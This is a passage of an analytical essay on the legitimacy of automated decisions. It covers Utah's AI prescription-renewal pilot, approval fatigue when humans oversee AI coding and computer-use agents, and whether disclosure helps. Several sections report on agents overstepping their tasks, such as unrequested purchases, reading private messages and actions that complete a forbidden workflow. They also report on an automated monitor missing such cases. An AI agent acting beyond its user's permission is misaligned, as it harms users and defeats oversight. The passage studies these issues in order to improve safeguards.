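The answer also affects which risks a device should take. Suppose that if a car brakes, its passenger will certainly spend 10 days in hospital. If it swerves, the passenger has a 90% chance of escaping unhurt and a 10% chance of spending 80 days in hospital. Nobody else is in danger. Swerving leads to an average of 8 days in hospital (0.1 × 80), so a car programmed to minimize the average stay will swerve. Philosophers call this approach risk-neutral. Many passengers would be risk-averse and accept the certain 10 days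 to avoid the chance of 80, which is not obviously irrational.

A regulator looks at this choice differently because it will come up many times. Over 10,000 such crashes, braking leads to 100,000 days in hospital and swerving to about 80,000. The total for swerving varies by chance, but its standard deviation is only 2,400 days (80 × √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9)), so swerving is almost certain to save many thousands of days. Thoma concludes that if a device represents those who control many devices, risk neutrality is the only reasonable policy. If it represents its user, it should reflect the caution that people show in such choices, or at least let the user set it that way. Designers mostly build in risk neutrality without asking which of the two the device represents.

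The regulator's reasoning has two weak points. First, it assumes that the crashes are independent. If one software fault could make every swerve go wrong in the same week, a large number of cars would offer no protection. Second, each passenger has only one of these crashes, so the hospital days that other people are spared do not help the 1,000 or so who will spend 80 days there. A public body might reasonably choose braking if most citizens, each thinking of their own crash, prefer it. I therefore doubt that taking society's point of view settles the matter as firmly as Thoma suggests.

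Thoma also notes that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they did not control and that make sense only across many cases. If a regulator picks swerving because it gives the best overall outcome, the 1,000 unlucky passengers should at least not have to bear the consequences alone.

The two perspectives often agree when devices affect one another. Anna and Ben each have a selfish reason to accept a common setting, and Thoma also gives the examples of fuel-efficient driving and a coordinated driving style that prevents traffic jams. Cases like the passenger's are hard because a common rule improves the total but gives each user a gamble they would have turned down.

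### Reasons that everyone could accept

Even a rule with good results needs someone entitled to impose it. Stone and Mittelstadt separate this kind of legitimacy from fairness. A bail decision may be fair, but we can still ask why the magistrate is entitled to make it and a passer-by is not.

Asking each person for consent is the most familiar approach, but it often fails for automated systems because people cannot see how the systems work or cannot avoid them. A defendant scored by software before a bail hearing cannot choose another court. Asking the defendant to sign a consent form would not help much, since refusing might mean staying in jail.

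Popularity is not enough either. Volkswagen and Enron both had good reputations until their misconduct came out, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people become less willing to question an institution the more it becomes part of their daily lives. The crash surveys therefore give only limited support to collective approval. If 76% of people favour a setting, a regulator can conclude that it would be widely accepted, but not that anyone may impose it on the other 24%.

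One proposal is to require that automated decisions be justified by reasons all reasonable people could accept, even though they disagree about religion and morality. Reuben Binns makes this proposal in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), drawing on the idea of public reason from political philosophy, above all from John Rawls. A bank might defend its scoring model by saying that people who miss payments default more often. A refused applicant may dislike this reason but can see why it counts. The bank could not defend a lower score for divorced people by saying that divorce is sinful, because applicants of other faiths have no reason to accept the premise.

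Public reason is more useful for excluding rules than for choosing one. Everyone can understand the reasons for both "injure as few people as possible" and "never steer towards someone who was not already in danger", but in some crashes these rules require opposite things. Stone and Mittelstadt also expect public reason to leave many questions open, and they are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which power comes from a democratic decision. Public reasons could exclude some rules, and a legislature could choose among the rest.

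On this account, automation needs collective authorisation when it gives power to someone new or changes the power itself, as when a company's software takes over a task that the law reserves for licensed doctors. A lender that already has lawful power to refuse loans may need no further authorisation, so not every scoring model would require a new vote.

### What Utah waived and what patients agree to

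In January 2026, Utah allowed a system made by the company Doctronic to begin renewing prescriptions. Patients cannot easily test whether the software will notice a dangerous drug interaction, so the state has a role even though each patient, unlike the cyclist, can be asked for approval.

A 2024 law created Utah's AI policy office and lets it temporarily suspend particular rules so that companies can test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives the terms, which all parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division will not enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's system. It will also relax some rules on remote care and take no action against clinicians who let their names be used on renewals without dealing with the patient. Privacy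 law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

The waiver covers only state enforcement. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Its list had about 190 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system also checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and a pharmacist who has doubts can also refer a case to a doctor.

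Before any of this, Doctronic must tell patients who it is, that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge the notice and consent to take part, and they can ask for a human doctor at any point. The required notice does not include how often doctors disagree with the system or whether a doctor will check the patient's renewal. Under the test in *Canterbury*, a reasonable patient might well want to know both.

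The agreement says that it "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of Doctronic's use of AI. In practice it is close to an approval, because the company would be breaking state law without it. Patients who hear that Utah allows the service will probably assume that somebody has found it safe.

Some of the terms patients accepted show why their signatures were not enough. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. A patient with two days of tablets left is in no position to negotiate such terms, but a regulator can do so on behalf of all patients.

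The memorandum also left patients to decide whether Doctronic could retrieve their doctor's full record, which may contain blood tests and diagnoses that the prescription database lacks. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to allow this or take a free video appointment, and note their reasons if they decline. It rejected a strict requirement partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many might lose access. But the office acknowledged that past records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. It proposed firmer rules for the riskier drugs and wanted flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, taken off the list.

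### Three phases and five months of figures

The agreement reduces human review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

From phase two on, a patient may have taken the tablets before a doctor sees the case. Phase one is therefore supposed to show that this is safe, but 250 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous and each patient had one renewal, phase one would have a 78% chance of including no dangerous case (0.999²⁵⁰). Across all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the chance would still be 29%.

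In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought this appropriate in 69% of them and too cautious in 31%.

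Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals. Doctors would agree with about 655 of these and hesitate over the other 65. The system would pass on the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Passing on requests unnecessarily takes up time, but the 65 renewals that doctors would hesitate over matter more for safety.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had hesitated. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, which would leave about 22 of the 720 without support from either. The second review could only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, describes the result as reviewers agreeing with the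 system as often as they agreed with each other.

These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so if the system failed to ask about a new kidney problem, they might not have known about it either. The state has since started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence yet of benefit to patients. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one.

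### The licensing board's complaint

In a letter of 20 April, the doctors on the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and asked the state to suspend it. Their medical objection was that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may adjust the dose, notice a side effect or find that the drug no longer works. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises a related worry, that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems.

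The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. It also reminded the 11 members who had signed the letter that the board should make such recommendations through public meetings.

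The first of these answers is a good reason not to suspend phase one. The others do not address the complaint. The office chose its own reviewers, and advice given after the decision is of little use. The demand for openness also applies to the state, which signed the agreement more than two months before the launch and could have brought it to one of the board's public meetings. Researchers who want to test an emergency drug without patients' consent must first consult the community and announce their plans. The comparison is not exact, because Utah's patients do consent, but they rely on the state to judge safety, which they cannot do themselves.

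Democratic authorisation is also weaker here than it looks. Elected legislators approved a programme for testing AI in any industry, but they did not vote on prescriptions and left an office to decide which medical rules to suspend. Such delegation is normal and often sensible, but it makes the office's own procedure more important.

That procedure has improved. The office set up a joint working group with the board and asked for its help assessing about 40 new proposals. On 5 October the office announced three more health pilots, including another renewal service, from August AI. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the August AI service will have outside evaluators, better access to health records and a formula for deciding which drugs are too risky.

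Another new pilot, Nolla Health's, goes further than Doctronic's because its app can issue a first prescription. The app scores acne from photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe a cream or gel. Doctors check the prescriptions of the first 100 patients in advance and those of the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee these reviews, and that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before the state approved its pilot.

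Nolla's agreement also sets a fixed standard for moving to the next phase. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), doctors must agree with at least 95% of Nolla's prescriptions, and it cannot miss any case in which the patient must not have the drug. Doctronic's agreement measures how often doctors agree with the system but sets no pass mark. Under Nolla's 95% mark, Doctronic would fail with its 91% figure and pass with its 97% figure, so a regulator needs to decide which figure counts before it sees the results.

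## Whether people who approve really decide

Explicit approval protects people only if they consider the request before they click "approve". Otherwise, they leave the decision to whoever wrote the request. The usual worry is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many requests in a row. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both call approval fatigue a core weakness of asking users to confirm actions.

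### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing software and running commands on a user's computer. It used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that compared the two arrangements.

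A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes a chart caption that describes the testers as paid developers, so most should have been able to recognise the danger.

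The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them review whatever it let through would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click.

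Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses. If every tester had stayed as alert as the early group, they would have caught about 180 of the 1,053 commands, and five out of six would still have gone through.

### What the testers had at stake

The testers worked in an environment prepared for the study, not on their own projects. They had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and they could reasonably assume that the vendor's set-up was safe. A developer whose own customer database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and developers at work have deadlines. The 13.6% is a poor estimate of what people catch in their own work. It is better evidence that people with no reason to expect danger will approve a plainly dangerous command.

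People do much better when they know what to look for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and across about 40,000 plays the average player caught two-thirds of them. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out a folder of old build files. Only about one in five players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The game used different commands and people, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the warning.

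Anthropic's article does not report how many safe commands its testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does give such a figure for an earlier version of auto mode, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

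That error matters for the argument about approval because, although software can learn to recognise a destructive command, users know better than the software what they agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex.

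A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people approve without really deciding. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and 20 are things the user would rather do differently. A user who reads every request refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random without reading any has the same approval rate, but will probably stop none of the dangerous ones. To tell these users apart, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous, as they did in the experiment.

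The 39% shows that users are willing to say no when an agent asks about what they want done. It doesn't prove that they read plans carefully, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one, and a plan contains more choices on which people's tastes differ.

People may also object less because the software has improved. Anthropic found that interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session over several months, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from confirming each step to watching and stepping in.

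Other habits are harder to justify. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 30.8% of surveyed software practitioners said they review an agent's changes step by step, and several interviewees skipped the agent's explanations because reading them took too long.

Some requests also give even a careful reader too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. The command that players of the browser game missed most often was of this type. Almost 65% approved it, even though the log just above the request showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

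### Pilots who had to consent

Professional training does not remove the problem. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied automation that proposes an action and carries it out only if the pilot agrees, which is level 5 on the 1978 scale. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic controllers). Each descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

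*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper on this research, explains the types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance is unsuitable or impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot does not expect, or does more or less than expected.

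The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete the altitude limits already stored for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if the new runway is parallel to the old one and controllers still expect the pilot to keep to the limits. Pilots tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect, so they look for the new runway on the display and find it, but nothing prompts them to look for the missing limits.

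Convenient automation can make people less likely to notice errors. Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude, because they were less aware of their own altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. But Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with little trust in automation were also worse at detecting conflicts, as were those with a lot of trust in air traffic control.

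The same thing could easily happen with a personal agent. Suppose a user asks it to move a meeting to Thursday, and it requests permission to "update the event". The user carefully checks the day and approves, but does not check who will be notified. The update also emails all 40 guests, including a client who was not supposed to know about the delay.

### Forms and notices

Developers and pilots answer many requests, while a patient or website visitor may face only one form at a time. Research on forms and notices, most of it older, suggests that habit affects these decisions too. *Trained to accept?* (2010), by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, tested different versions of a consent dialogue on about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the dialogue resembled a software licence, and less likely when its buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary.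 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in a 2012 study that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an Android app.

Another weakness of cookie notices is that the website's operator designs the question. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, reports a small field experiment with 40 people in which removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The change presumably affected people's answers without affecting their views about tracking.

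Medical research does better, since participants usually discuss the study with someone before they sign. But Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies of people in clinical trials and found that about three-quarters understood that they could withdraw at any time, and only about half understood that their treatment would be chosen at random. These figures support the view of the judges in *Montgomery* that a signature is not enough, although a person can misunderstand how treatments are chosen and still have thought hard about whether to take part.

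### Asking less often

Supporters of human approval reply that most of these failures come from asking badly. They want systems to ask less often, ask about plans and aims, show people the consequences, and slow down irreversible steps. Recent experiments have tested several of these remedies.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for requesting approval rarely. It compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth request, the busier reviewer is approving out of habit and may miss an attack that the other would have caught. The safest number of requests could therefore be well below the maximum.

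A preregistered experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers a mild test. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let 8 actions through and asked about the other 10. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, and then received about 11 requests on average.

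The group that answered every request approved 40% of the unrequested actions. The group with 10 requests approved 46%, and the group with its own rules approved 67% of those it saw. Fewer requests did not make people more careful. But 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the result does not refute the argument about five hundred requests.

The 67% needs some adjustment because people who had chosen "never" did not see the actions they had banned. With automatic decisions included, 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60%) went ahead in that group, still well above 40%. The participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they had postponed most decisions instead of making them in advance.

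Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance that they forgot to request. More worryingly, Yan found that participants in the group with its own rules approved 24 of the 56 requests involving actions they had not asked for and had earlier said the assistant should never take. This group also felt about as much in control as the others did, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a user is protected.

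### Asking about plans

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing users the plan before consequential work begins, then asking about a single step only if it is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of supervision with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based designs, but people's ability to stop such an action once it was visible did not improve by an equally large amount.

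Letting users correct a plan can prevent mistakes that they would otherwise have to catch later. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details. For example, a user may rightly approve the plan "Email the accounts to our accountant", but the agent may then pick the wrong address.

A few checks along the way could help with this. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a mathematical model to choose when an agent should stop for confirmation. In their experiment with 48 people, participants finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. People evidently accept some interruption if it saves them from redoing work, but these figures do not show how closely they read each request.

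### Showing the consequences

A request can look harmless when the harm depends on earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a short approval request gives the user no reason to refuse.

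Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four designs. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The design built around consequences quoted the user's original limit and stated that the attachment came from raw invoices, but it left the user to decide whether that was allowed.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
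|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. It is less certain that arranging the facts around the consequence helped further. After adjustment, that design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

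Even with the best design, users approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests in a test where half the requests were harmful. They also took twice as long as with the short description. At 100 requests a day, a user would spend about 55 minutes on approvals instead of 27, so this remedy works only if the system also asks less often.

Clearer displays can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), cited by Hossain and colleagues, a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence. If a software-written summary of consequences is wrong, a user who relies on it may be worse off than one who reads the log.

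### Adding a delay

The evidence for delay comes mainly from research on AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people stop and think, such as by making them wait to see the AI's suggestion. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they received the advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave the delay out.

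Yan proposes a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, but did not test it. This would treat silence as permission. For an irreversible step such as a large bank transfer, supporters of approval would instead want the system to wait for the user's answer and not accept one in the first few seconds. That pause would give people time to reconsider, but it would not have helped the pilots who did not know what to check.

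### An experiment that could settle it

The main open question is whether people miss dangerous requests because they get too many requests or because they judge them poorly even when there are few. To test this, researchers could recruit people who use agents for their own work and get their general consent to occasional tests. They could randomly assign some to about five requests a day and others to a hundred, for several months. They would occasionally insert a dangerous request that cannot really run, and count the dangerous requests people approve and the safe ones they refuse.

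If each person saw one dangerous request, such a trial would need about 460 people for each design to reliably detect a difference like the one between 32.5% and 24.2% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's study had more than twice that many people in total.

If people who get five requests a day catch most of the dangerous ones, the remedy is to ask less often. If they still miss five out of six, approval is a weak safeguard against technical dangers, and automatic checks should provide most of the protection. Neither result would show whether patients really decide about their own treatment. To find that out, researchers would have to record what matters to patients before the consultation, and check afterwards whether they can say what they agreed to and whether it fits those priorities.

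## Whether disclosure helps the person who is told

Disclosure demands less of people than approval does, since the decision stands whether or not they read the notice. It might still help in three ways. People who know how an operator reached a decision can contest it or go elsewhere. Operators who have to reveal their methods may choose them more carefully. And telling people may be a way of treating them with respect, even if nothing else changes. Researchers can test the first two against evidence. The third is a moral claim, which evidence cannot refute, though it can show how burdensome acting on that claim would be.

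### How many people appeal

Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes a lawsuit brought by the estate of Gene Lokken and others. According to the lawsuit, Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 and went to a nursing facility to recover. His insurer, part of UnitedHealth Group, soon stopped paying and rejected his appeal. He stayed for about another year, until his death, and the care cost about $150,000. The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program that compares each patient with a database of six million others and estimates when care should end. They say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed such refusals, and that about 90% of the appeals succeeded.

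The company that built the program, naviHealth, said it was not used to decide coverage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies most of the allegations. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

Official figures exist for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own health insurance. These plans often require approval before they pay for care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all such requests. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers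 only nursing facilities. PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026) gives the inspector general's main results.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to nH Predict, according to the complaint | About 0.2% | About 90% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Admission to a nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |

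The complaint's 0.2% is far below the official rates, but they measure different things. The official figures cover requests for approval and include appeals made by doctors, whereas Lokken's insurer ended payment for a stay that had already begun.

### Why 90% is not the error rate

News reports and social media posts have said that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the lawsuit bases this figure on the refusals that people appealed. If an insurer refuses 10,000 patients and 0.2% of them appeal, there are 20 appeals. If 18 succeed, the success rate is 90%, but nobody has checked the other 9,980 refusals.

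The official data leave a smaller but still very wide gap. In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of these refusals and won about 380,000 of the appeals, at least in part. If we count every successful appeal as an error, the appeal data are consistent with an error rate of 9%, which assumes that all the unchallenged refusals were correct, and with one of 98%, which assumes that they were all wrong.

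The error rate may be lower among the unchallenged refusals, partly because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the original request. KFF points out that the request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

Some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can. Michigan reviewed only the unemployment fraud findings that people had not appealed, and it reversed 70% of them. So the lack of an appeal is weak evidence that a refusal was right.

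The success rate of appeals also varies greatly with the type of care. In the same month, insurers reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation facilities, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). The 95% rate for nursing facilities is much higher, which makes those refusals look especially doubtful. The inspector general still could not tell from such data how many refusals were improper. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that the office plans to examine a sample of case files. If the sample is random and includes unchallenged refusals, it could show what share of all refusals were improper.

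Even patients who win an appeal usually wait in hospital while the insurer reconsiders, often for five or six days, which exposes them to infections and falls.

These figures suggest that telling people about a refusal prompts only a minority to contest it. They are weaker evidence about the value of disclosing the software involved. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth's employees could not share nH Predict's reports with patients or their doctors. A patient told only that payment ends on Friday can argue for more time, but could correct a specific error if also told that the estimate assumed one fracture when there were two.

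### Whether employers become more careful

Disclosure could protect people who never appeal if it led operators to choose better systems. New York City's Local Law 144 is based on this idea. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law doesn't prohibit tools that do badly in the audit, on the assumption that employers would rather use a fairer tool than publish embarrassing results.

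*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents in October and November 2023 as if they were job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students and researchers found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices. Eleven had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

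The missing documents do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, and two employers with the same software can reach different answers. Some may also have emailed their notices after people applied, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

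By their main measure, the published audits showed little sign of discrimination. This measure, the impact ratio, divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were.

That could mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with bad results kept them private. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Publishing a poor result can help someone sue for discrimination, so an employer's lawyers may well consider a fine for not publishing the smaller risk.

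The study found one employer that had changed its behaviour, choosing not to use automated tools for jobs in New York City although it used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because no law requires employers to publish the biases of their human recruiters.

Later official audits found that the city was doing little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed July 2023 to June 2025 and reported that the city's enforcement agency had trouble detecting violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI (announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one problem among 32 companies, and the state's auditors found 17. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has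 promised improvements. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a similar weakness in how the city tracks its own AI tools, since it relies on its agencies to report them.

A duty to disclose does little to change what operators do if they decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks. Disclosure to someone with the power to investigate is more promising. In March 2026 the court in the Lokken case ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). If the court lets the families sue on behalf of other patients, those documents could help people who never appealed. Patients insured by another company, Cigna, have asked to represent three million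 members in a case about automated refusals, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

### What disclosure does to trust

Critics of disclosure also have evidence that it makes people trust the operator less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who judged people or companies that did or did not disclose their use of AI. Trust fell in every experiment. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

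- students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading;
- investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use;
- clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell most when someone else revealed the use of AI.

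A smaller experiment in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* helps explain why. In it, 94 people read a letter in which a warehouse's managing director dismissed an employee. Those who learned that ChatGPT had drafted the letter gave the director an average trust score of 2.38, versus 2.81 from the others, a difference of almost half a standard deviation. They also found his way of working less typical and thought him less committed and less authentic. If AI makes people suspicious because it is unusual, the loss of trust may shrink as AI use becomes routine.

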